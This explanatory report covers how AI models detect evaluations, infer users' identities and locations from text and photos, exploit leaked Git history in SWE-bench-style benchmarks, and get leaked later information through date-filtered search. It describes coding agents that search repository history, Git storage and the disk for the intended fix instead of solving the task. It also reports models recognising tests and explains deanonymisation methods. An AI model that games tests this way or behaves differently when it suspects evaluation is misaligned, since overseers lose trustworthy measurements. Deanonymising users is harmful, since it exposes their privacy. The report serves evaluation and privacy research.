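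### What gives a test away

A model can often tell a test from real use by the wording of the request alone. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2 recognised a test, its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

Test prompts also tend to be tidier than real ones. A test question about building permits would probably state every relevant fact and specify the form of the answer. A clerk at the planning office is more likely to write "same problem as the Hill Street one, see p. 3" and attach the wrong file. *EvalDetectBench* includes questions about such differences that direct the model to consider whether the phrasing seems spontaneous and whether the person already appears to know what a good answer would look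 like.

Sometimes a single sentence is the main clue. One task was to make a spreadsheet of a business's profits and losses, and the prompt mentioned that somebody would grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the remark about grading as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 classified the same task as practical work because real workplaces also review work.

Simulated environments provide further clues that a prompt is a test. Many safety tests use Petri, a program in which one AI model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that, without enough guidance, the model running the simulation can invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results and behave unlike a real user. The tested models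 also often cited the stakes as a clue, since they were higher than in ordinary coding work.

Invented names and odd dates are harder to assess, because these measurements don't separate them from other clues. An unfamiliar company name may be real, and a date that conflicts with the attached files might come from a carelessly written test or from a clerk's old template.

Models also consider the possibility of a simulation without being asked. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), researchers ran simulated tests in Petri and searched the models' written reasoning. In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. They often reached the wrong answer. Every model except GPT-6 Astra said the services were real more often than it said they were simulated, and both claims often appeared in the same transcript.

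### Making simulated tests more realistic

A test can look artificial because of its task or because of the environment the model works in. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues started with records of their institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. A language model summarised each task, and a modified version of Petri re-created it with instructions and tools closely based on Claude Code's. Three Claude models then saw pairs of sessions, one real and one re-created, and had to pick which was the test.

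Most models did worse than chance at identifying which of two sessions was the test. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. If both sessions are equally likely to be the test, an answer with that accuracy provides only about 0.04 bits of information, compared with the 1 bit needed to be certain. The real sessions all contained replies by Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each re-creation contained replies by the model doing the judging, so differences in style may have affected the results.

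The same software was less successful at disguising scenarios in which a model could sabotage safety research. All three models still found these more test-like than the real sessions. Better tools can't remove a clue in the task itself. Souly and colleagues consider this kind of recognition partly unavoidable, though they point out that if such tasks became common in real use, they would give a model the same reason to suspect a test there.

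Newer models are harder to convince that a test is real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise the simulator's messages before they were sent. At each turn, the simulator drafted four candidate messages or tool results and revised each one twice, and the copy picked the most realistic. Afterwards, the tested model compared the transcript with a genuine one. A model that could not tell them apart would rank the simulation as more realistic half the time.

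| Tested model | Simulation ranked as more realistic, before | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The real transcripts here were ordinary chats, so the subject alone could have revealed many of the simulations. To control for this, the researchers also started simulations with the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each with the original. With the best single method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 still ranked the simulation as more realistic in fewer than 20% of pairs, far from the near-chance results of Souly and colleagues. The newer models may be better at spotting simulations, or comparing a simulation directly with the original session may make small differences easier to see.

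A simpler approach is to reword the test. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* rewrote prompts from a set of 371 role-playing tasks to look more like real use while keeping their meaning, and the average realism score rose by 30%. That score came from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, so the increase doesn't show that a model asked to identify the tests would make more mistakes.

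### Tests built from real conversations

Examiners can also reuse real conversations. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed deleting the last reply in a conversation and having another model write a new one. The user's messages don't have to be made to look realistic, because a real user wrote them for a real purpose.

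Williams and colleagues tested this in their later study of simulated deployment. They compared about 300,000 real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with about 224,000 replayed ones and six groups of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 wrote all the replies, and a separate run of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or a test. The researchers also checked how often the replying model's reasoning mentioned a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

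| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Own reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (public, coding) | 100% | 0% |
| AIME (public, mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private) | 98.89% | 0% |
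| MonorepoBench (private, coding) | 99.51% | 0% |

For a single yes-or-no answer, AUROC is the average of the share of tests caught and the share of real conversations labelled correctly. Measured against real conversations, it is about 0.97 for each group of conventional tests and 0.50 for the replayed ones. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled as tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

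OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) concludes that models don't seem able to distinguish replayed conversations from real ones. The figures support this for ordinary chats, although GPT-5.2 had to say whether a conversation was a test, not whether somebody had replaced its last reply.

Replaying a coding session is harder, because the new model may run commands that the old one never ran. OpenAI used another model to simulate the tool results, and a detector based on GPT-5.4 had to pick the real ending from a pair. At first, the detector was wrong only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. The detector's error rate rose to 49.5%, about chance. But the researchers had tuned the simulator against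 this detector over eight rounds, while also improving the detector, so a different one might do better.

After the end of a conversation is replaced, the earlier replies can still reveal which model family wrote them. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations, the original model's identity still explained 8.4–11.3% of the variation in scores, about as much as when they replaced nothing. They recommend using conversations from the same family as the model under test.

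More fundamentally, replay tests only the kinds of request people already make. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Examiners who need a rare or dangerous situation still have to invent one. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a compromise called LURE, which replays a real session and adds the test request at the end. That request can still give the model a clue that it is being tested.

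### What a correct guess can mean

Asking a model whether a conversation is a test prompts it to consider the possibility. GPT-5.2 classified 99.99% of the scheming tests correctly when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning during only 26.8% of them. The first figure is probably close to an upper limit on how often the model recognises these tests in practice. The second may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

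Even when a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test, it may not firmly believe it. Souly and colleagues counted any reference to a possible test, including hypothetical ones. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such references in 36.3% of cases and the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The models often then reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

AUROC partly corrects for the effect of asking the question. If the question makes every transcript seem more suspicious by the same amount, their order and the AUROC stay the same. But if it raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous real conversations, it will distort the AUROC, and researchers can't measure that distortion by asking more questions of the same kind.

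A correct guess may also come from memory. SWE-Bench and AIME are public, so a model could have seen their questions during training and recognised them. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists limiting what models learn about evaluations in training as one possible remedy. But GPT-5.2 also identified about 99% of OpenAI's private tests, so memory of published questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model may still have learned from public tests what tests generally look like.

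Finally, these studies use a far higher share of tests than a model in everyday service would receive. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the planning office chatbot's conversations is a test, and the chatbot classifies them as accurately as GPT-5.2 did. It would identify the test but also mislabel about 54 real conversations as tests, so less than 2% of the conversations it labelled as tests would be tests.

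## What a user's text and photographs reveal about the user

A clerk's question is phrased less tidily than an examiner's, and the phrasing also gives a model information about the clerk. People's words depend partly on where they live, how old they are and what they do all day, and a model learns many of these patterns in training. It can use them to make guesses about a user without a network connection.

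### The first large measurement

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer personal attributes from text. The researchers collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the comments and labelled up to eight attributes per person: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave each person's comments to nine models and asked them to infer the same attributes.

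GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the researchers were reasonably sure of, and with three guesses, it matched 95.2%. Its first guesses matched 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age, 71.6% for occupation and 62.5% for income.

The human readers could see which Reddit forum a comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases, while the models had only the text. For 51 of the labels, the readers needed the forum's name, such as r/Houston, but GPT-4 got many of those right without it. Nobody asked the Reddit users for the true answers, so the 85.5% measures agreement with careful readers, who may have made some of the same mistakes as the model.

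A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out personal information. In a simulation by Staab and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4 chatted with other copies that played users and had instructions not to reveal personal information. The first copy correctly inferred the users' location, age or sex 59.2% of the time.

### A message that states no personal facts

Suppose somebody sends this message to an isolated chatbot:

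> Can you shorten this note to the parents? I still have to colour-code the preps' reading folders before the bell, and I've just spent ten minutes behind a ute that was waiting to do a hook turn. It was quicker by tram, back when they had conductors.

The writer doesn't give a place, an age or a job, but there are clues to all three:

- "Colour" is the British spelling, so the writer is probably not American.
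- "Ute" is the usual word for a pickup truck in Australia and New Zealand.
- In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the far left of the road, which keeps the tram tracks clear. Melbourne is known for them. When a Reddit-style comment in *Beyond Memorization* mentioned one, GPT-4 inferred that its author lived there.
- "Preps" are children in their first year of school in Melbourne's state, Victoria, and in some other parts of Australia. Somebody who sorts their folders before the bell is probably a teacher or a classroom assistant.
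- Melbourne's trams lost their conductors in the late 1990s, so a person who remembers them is probably at least in their mid-thirties.

Any of these conclusions could be wrong. The writer might be a parent who helps out in the mornings, for example.

Singling out one of about 8.2 billion people takes about 33 bits of information (log₂ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 32.9), where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The digital-rights group EFF calculated 32.6 bits for the 2007 population, and the 1.6 billion people added since then raise that figure by only about a third of a bit. The table shows how many of the 33 bits the message provides, using invented round numbers for the teachers.

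| Conclusion | People left | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Melbourne | 5,000,000 | 10.7 |
| Works with first-year pupils | 4,000 | 10.3 |
| Remembers tram conductors | 2,000 | 1.0 |

That makes 22 bits, with 11 still to find.

"Colour" and "ute" are missing from the table because they are correlated with the hook turn. Suppose that a quarter of the world's people live where British spelling is usual. By itself, "colour" would then supply 2 bits. "Ute" would supply 8, because Australia and New Zealand have about 33 million people. Adding the 10.7 bits from the hook turn would give 20.6 bits about the writer's location, which would leave about 5,000 people. But Melbourne has 5 million, and nearly all of them would write "colour" and "ute". The correct sum for two clues A and B is:

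log₂ (1/P(A)) + log₂ (1/P(B given A))

If A is the hook turn and B is "colour", P(B given A) is close to 1, and the second term is close to zero.

In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, the mathematician Cook adds up the information in three facts that are closer to independent. A US postal code supplies 13.8 bits on average, sex 1 bit and a full date of birth 14.9 bits. The total is 29.7 bits, more than the 29 that would be enough to identify one American. Yet the three facts single out only 87% of Americans, according to a well-known result by Latanya Sweeney, cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that some postal codes have far more residents than others. In EFF's figures, 21,733 people lived in the postal code for Beverly Hills and only 452 in one in Louisville, so the Louisville code supplied 5.6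 more bits.

No one can prove that a combination of clues is unique without a complete register of the population, as Hayes (2014) points out in *Uniquely Me!*, so an identification made without one is only probable.

Identifying a user on an isolated network usually takes far fewer than 33 bits, because few people can use the system. If the planning office has 40 staff, singling out one takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. A mention of the Hill Street application and a habit of writing "cheers" might be enough, if the model has information about the staff to compare these details with.

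### Inference from chat histories

Conversations with a chatbot can be more revealing than forum posts because they accumulate over months. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. These people had also reported their age, gender and country, so the researchers could check inferences about them. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves explicitly, then gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that could run on an isolated server.

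The recall figures in the study imply that the model identified the right country for about 81% of users and the right gender for 76%, compared with 66% for always answering "male". The model chose the right one of four age brackets for 52% of users, compared with 40% for always choosing the most common bracket. Most of the information about country and gender was in the first 5% of a user's history. Language partly revealed country, since few people outside Brazil write to a chatbot in Brazilian Portuguese.

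The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, and its explanations often cited questions about software or finance. It placed many Nigerians and Pakistanis in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

A confident guess is therefore weak evidence that a message contained the information. *DAIQ* (2025) tests this by giving models questions with no demographic clues, where the right response is to decline to guess. The teacher's message is an intermediate case. If 85% of people in such jobs are women, guessing "woman" is reasonable, and knowing the job reduces the uncertainty about the writer's sex from 1 bit to 0.61. But the guess is based on what the model learned about teachers in general, and it would be wrong for every man who does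 the job.

### Recognising a writer's style

Some users can be identified by name from their writing. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft, and the model named her as the most likely author. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that she got the same result on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's API, so her account details were probably not the source.

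Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes a replication by the journalist Tom Chivers, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which the model might have seen in training. *claude knows who you are* gives stronger evidence. Its author, Stevens, who considers himself among the internet's most minor personalities, reports that the model recognised him even from his standing instructions for Claude, after he had removed his location and his most distinctive preferences.

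Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested this on a much larger scale. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' identities had ever become public. The task was easier because only a few thousand people review for ICML, but the model also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, where there are far more possible authors.

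The results depended on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, and 2% of those by people who had not posted there. Claude Opus 5.5 did not name the writer of any of the 91 stories by people it rated as unknown to it. Piper's friends who had published little were not identified either, although the model sometimes guessed someone else in their social circle, which is itself informative.

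An isolated model should therefore recognise mainly people who had written a lot before its training ended. A county clerk with no public writing would probably stay anonymous. The choice of model also matters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested on this task, named 5.4% of the ICML reviewers. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), open models did poorly when given only candidates' names, and better when given samples of each candidate's writing. The planning office's retrieval corpus could supply such samples if it contains years of signed memos.

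It is harder to establish which features of a text lead a model to identify its writer. Piper found the models' explanations "often absolute nonsense" and suspects that the models make them up after naming the writer. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon check 5,414 factual claims from such explanations against web searches, and it judged 95.9% of them supported. Both findings can be right, because a model can make a true statement about a reviewer's research without having used that fact to identify the reviewer.

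In another test, Opus 5.5 had to suggest two researchers who work on a paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of 34 papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it had to name the author from the full text, it was right for 76%. Because the questions were different, the gap between 53% and 76% can't be attributed entirely to style, but subject matter clearly accounts for many of the correct identifications.

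Sometimes the software provides the user's identity. In an early run, Desai and colleagues saw Claude Code quote the account holder's email address when it attributed a text to that person. An office chatbot that puts the user's login name in the context would make it unnecessary to infer who the user is.

### Linking accounts with and without web search

Some of the most striking results on anonymity relied on web searches. Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents with search tools the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, after removing names and direct links. The agents identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. These users had all linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. A model without network access could have inferred much of the same information about their careers, but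 it could not have searched for people who matched that description.

A second experiment used no web search. The researchers looked for the accounts matching 987 LinkedIn profiles in a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News users. For each profile, a similarity search like the one in a vector store picked the 100 closest accounts, and language models chose among them. With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were correct, this method found 45.1% of the matching accounts. An older method based on fixed categories such as city and employer found 0.1%.

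This could work on an air-gapped system, but only if somebody had loaded the pool onto it. An intelligence agency with an archive of intercepted messages has such a pool, and an office with a staff directory has a small one.

The researchers also measured how weak clues add up. They split the activity of each Reddit user who discussed films into two profiles, then tried to match the profiles. At 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten reported matches were right, the method found 3.1% of the matches when the two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% when they had ten or more.

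### Location from photographs

A photograph can reveal a location even if the file's metadata has no coordinates. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) lists landmarks, written text, road signs, architecture, vegetation and terrain among the evidence a model can use. A picture attached to a permit application might show a house number, a local builder's sign and a species of street tree, and the model can combine these as it would clues in a message.

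*GeoShield* (2025) cites an earlier study in which OpenAI's o3, the model that Los Alamos installed, located photographs to street level in 60% of cases. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes o3 as significantly more accurate than people without special training. But o3 can search the web where its operator allows it, so these results may overstate what it could do on Venado. Tools improved results in *GEO-Detective* (2025), which describes an agent that uses them to work through a photograph in several steps. The agent was more accurate in difficult cases and answered "unknown" less than half as often. Some tools of this kind, such as one that enlarges part of an image, would work offline, but a web search for similar pictures would not.

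### Removing names and rewriting the text

The usual defence is to remove identifying details before the model receives the text. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft tool that masked names, places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, after the tool had removed the place names it found.

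Masking worked best where people stated the facts outright. For the attributes that human readers found easiest to infer, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For the hardest ones, it fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, a difference of only one correct answer (from 9 to 8 out of 13). In the teacher's message, a masking tool might mask only the word "ten".

A stronger defence is to have a language model rewrite the whole text. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to make each author's style less identifiable without changing the meaning, then measured how often models could still name the author.

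| Text | Model naming the author | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% |
| Public peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% |

Rewriting the papers and stories did little to hide who wrote them, probably because their content, such as an unusual research problem, still made the authors recognisable.

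Removing content as well would protect the author better but could make the text less useful. *GRASP* (2026) trains a model to balance the two, scoring each rewrite on how well it hides personal attributes, preserves the meaning and remains readable. The right balance depends on the task, and *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) describes choosing it as a risk assessment. The teacher could delete the second half of the message, because the chatbot doesn't need to know about the traffic to shorten a note, but a clerk who asks whether a building may stand two metres from the boundary of a particular plot has to identify the plot.

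An isolated office would also have to do the rewriting on its own machines, perhaps with a small model. In a common method, one model keeps rewriting a text until another can no longer infer the author's attributes. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that this method is prone to "utility collapse" on smaller local models, which may remove so much detail that the text no longer serves its purpose.

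## Code repositories that contained the answers to offline tests

Rewriting a message changes only its visible text, but a file can also hold information that doesn't show when someone opens it, such as an earlier draft or where a photograph was taken. The best-documented leak of this kind happened in SWE-bench, a widely used test of how well AI models fix software bugs.

SWE-bench uses real bugs that programmers have already fixed. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 of them from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI. The model gets a description of the bug and a copy of the project from before the fix. It does not see the tests that will check its work, according to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that the copies still contained later project history, including fixes the model was not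 meant to see, and that some agents had found that history.

### What a version history contains

Most programmers track their projects with Git, a version-control program. Each time a programmer records a step of work, Git stores a commit, which contains a snapshot of the whole project, the author's name, a message about the change and a link to the previous commit. Git keeps these commits in a hidden folder beside the project's ordinary files, along with labels that point to particular commits. A branch is a label that moves forward as a line of work continues, while a tag usually marks a release. A log records where the labels pointed in the past.

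Imagine that a user reports a bug on Tuesday, a programmer commits the fix on Thursday, and somebody copies the whole project on Friday to make a test out of it. The test builder resets the copy to Tuesday's commit. Git puts Tuesday's versions of the ordinary files back and moves one label, but it leaves Thursday's commit in the hidden folder. Moving or deleting a label never deletes the commits themselves, as Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?*

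An agent may be able to find Thursday's commit through another branch or through the tag for a release that came out on Friday. If the builder deletes those labels, the log may still list the commit. Even without a log entry, the commit remains in Git's storage, where a program can find it. Git removes unlabelled commits only in an occasional cleanup, which by default keeps recent commits and any that the log lists. To remove the fix, the builder has to delete the labels and the log entries, then force a cleanup that includes recent commits.

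None of this requires a network connection, because the fix was on the disk before the test began.

### What the SWE-bench team found and removed

In one reported run, Claude Sonnet 4 was working on a bug in version 5.2.4 of pytest, a tool for testing Python code. It concluded that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it should apply the same fix.

The SWE-bench team accepted that the copies were faulty. One member called it a classic bug and said the team had believed its code for removing later history was sufficient. Another wrote that only recent models seemed to exploit the history that remained, perhaps because of something they had learned in post-training.

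It is unclear how many runs the leak affected. A team member estimated that it was a tiny fraction of runs by a tiny fraction of agents, and said that the overall trends still held. But the maintainers had also written that they had done only a quick preliminary search and had no automatic way to check old runs. The estimate may be right, but it was not a count, so it can't be used to correct anyone's score.

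According to Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the team then removed the later history from the software images (ready-made copies of the test environment) that it distributes, and did further cleanup in early 2026. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Cursor had downloaded its images before the repair, so its tests still had the leak.

### Audits of other benchmarks in 2026

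Other benchmarks had copied SWE-bench's method, and some had the same fault. The AI company Poolside found it when a model in training improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The model's score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) traces the jump to project history that nobody had removed. In one run reproduced in the paper, the agent searched the history for a term from its task, found the commit that made the required change and displayed it in full.

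Multi-SWE-bench contained similar leftovers, as did, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual, which had removed other branches but kept tags. The published images of a fourth benchmark, SWE-PolyBench, did not contain the leak, but anybody who used its code to build a new set would have reintroduced it.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurement for an isolated system. With internet access disabled, the repositories' later history still raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by up to 6.9%. The researchers also told four Qwen models to consult the project's history before editing anything. Qwen3-Coder Next gained 21.12% with this instruction, and its score dropped to 43.39% when the researchers removed the later history. The 6.9% therefore partly reflects how often agents happened to check the history.

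*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares model scores on SWE-bench Multilingual before and after a full cleanup of the repositories' history. The code that built the benchmark's images had removed later history only from Python projects. Some task descriptions contained the reference number of the eventual fix, which an agent could look up in the remaining history. After the cleanup, none of the eight models tested scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

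In Jain's audit, an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without knowing which had passed. It judged that the model had taken the fix from history left in the repository in 9% of them, or about 66 runs, and had found it on the public web in 57%. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. These drops reflect the combined effect of removing the history and restricting web access. Since Opus 4.8 used the web far more often, most of its 14 extra points probably came from the web, and a model without network access would have gained much less.

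High scores on these tasks no longer depend on leaked fixes. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) removed the fixes from the history, blocked the network except for the connection to the model, and repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. It could not have looked up the fixes, though it may have remembered some from training.

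### Searching after the answers are gone

Gui's experiment suggests that models are unlikely to overlook traces of the answer left in a test environment. It used 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, including Linux, with the network blocked and all later commits deleted. Nearly every model tested still tried to recover the answer. They typically tried to solve the task legitimately first and, when they got stuck, searched the project's history, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk, including installed packages and temporary folders. Gui attributes this to training environments that leaked their answers and so rewarded models for searching.

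In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured such attempts with three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual. With later history deleted and the network off, the models tried to obtain the solution in 58.7–91.0% of runs, and a panel of AI judges rated the attempt successful in 23.9–34.0%. Attempts could still succeed with no solution left to find, probably because the researchers also counted code that a model reconstructed from its training data, which no cleanup of the disk can prevent. Gui counts such reconstruction as honest work. Telling the models to build the solution independently reduced attempts to 9.4–13.7% of runs.

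Looking through a project's history is also normal practice. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which the bug description hinted that an earlier change had caused the problem. The agent searched the history for the bug's number and found the fix. The paper calls the leak "structural" because a developer would have done the same. The agent got the fix from the history whether or not the search counts as cheating, though that question matters for judging its conduct.

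That benchmark now deletes the entire history and starts a new one with a single commit. This also removes older commits that a programmer could legitimately consult. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a compromise that deletes only the fix and everything after it. A program then checks Git's storage and cancels the run if any later commit is still there. A review of 386 completed runs still found five more leaks, in which the agent had opened an older commit that changed one of the same files as the fix, but deleting those commits would have changed the task.

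### Hidden information in ordinary files

Installed software can reveal that a task is out of date even if the project's history does not contain the fix. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the solution.

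The files that people give to an isolated chatbot can be just as informative. An architect might delete the sentence "The cellar floods every winter" from a Word document with change tracking on, then send the document to the planning office. If nobody has accepted the deletion, the sentence is still in the file even if it no longer appears on the page, usually with the architect's name and the time of the edit.

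| Hidden information | What it can reveal | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A software project's version history | Later fixes, authors and dates | Copying only the wanted files into a new project |
| A document's tracked changes and comments | Deleted wording, and who deleted it and when | Accepting or rejecting every change and deleting the comments |
| Author fields | The writer, the last editor and sometimes their employer | Clearing the document's properties |
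| Photo metadata | Coordinates, time and camera model | Exporting the picture without metadata |
| Package versions | The earliest date at which somebody could have set up the machine | Installing versions from the intended date |
| Modification times | When somebody last edited, copied or unpacked the file | Setting every file to the same fixed time |

Removing one clue from a repository can add another. Git gives files the current time when it restores them, so a project reset to its 2019 state may have modification times from the day somebody built the test. These timestamps would suggest a different year from the code.

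The coordinates hidden in a photo file are a small field, but they can add a lot of information. For example, an applicant might attach a close-up of a cracked brick that could be almost anywhere in the county. If the county covers 2,000 square kilometres and the coordinates are accurate to a square ten metres on each side, they single out one of 20 million squares. If every square is equally likely, the coordinates provide log₂ 20,000,000, or about 24.3, bits of information about where in the county the brick is, while the picture itself might provide close to none.

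An agent that can run programs on the original file can extract hidden details like these, much as the coding agents read Git's storage. A chatbot may receive only the page text, so the same upload may give the two systems different information, even if both run on the same isolated server.

### Why reading the visible content is not enough

Gupta and colleagues' comparison also shows why a careful reader could miss the SWE-bench leak. When they removed the later history, they left the project's ordinary files unchanged. Somebody who read every line of those files in both versions would have found no difference, because the fix was in the later history, which only one version contained.

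An inspector therefore has to examine everything stored in a file or folder, including parts that ordinary software doesn't display. This is difficult with an unfamiliar format, and the SWE-bench team's first cleanup failed even though Git's format is public and the team knew it well. Building a new file from only the content the system needs is usually safer than deleting hidden items from the old one. The planning office could copy the visible text of the architect's document into a plain text file, which would leave out the deleted sentence, the author's name and the edit times. However, this would also leave out the drawings, and the permit application would be of little use without them.

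## Web search restricted to before a date

Google lets users restrict search results to pages from before a given day. Forecasting researchers use this to give a model old news without recent news. The model needs no network connection, because the researchers' software runs the search and places the pages in the model's context. However, some of those pages contain information from after the chosen day.

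### Backtests and the Brier score

A backtest tests forecasting on past questions. The researcher picks a date and asks the model about something that was still undecided then. One question in Wang, Wang and Deng's *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) is set on 1 July 2026. The model has to give the probability that the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The quarter was over by then, but the estimate did not come out until 13 August. The model may use only material published before 1 July.

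Researchers run backtests mainly because forecasts of future events take weeks or months to check. Backtests are also unusually good for measuring temporal leakage, which occurs when information from after the cutoff date reaches the model. The cutoff defines exactly what the model should not know, and the outcomes are on record, so a researcher can add a suspect page to the context and measure how much closer the forecasts get to what happened.

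The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For N yes-or-no questions, let pᵢ be the model's probability for question i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful reference point for a forecaster with no information.

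Forecasters get the lowest expected squared error by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and answers 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Answering 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, and answering 50% would raise it to 0.25.

### How often date filters fail

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, made the first systematic study of these filters. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages from Google with the filter set to the day the question opened. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then rated each page for later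 information:

- 0: none, or nothing relevant to the question
- 1: on the topic, but no help in answering
- 2: a weak hint
- 3: a major clue, or the answer to part of the question
- 4: the answer itself

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with a page rated 1 or higher | 98.5% | 98.2% |
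| Questions with a page rated 2 or higher | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with a page rated 3 or higher | 71.0% | 81.2% |
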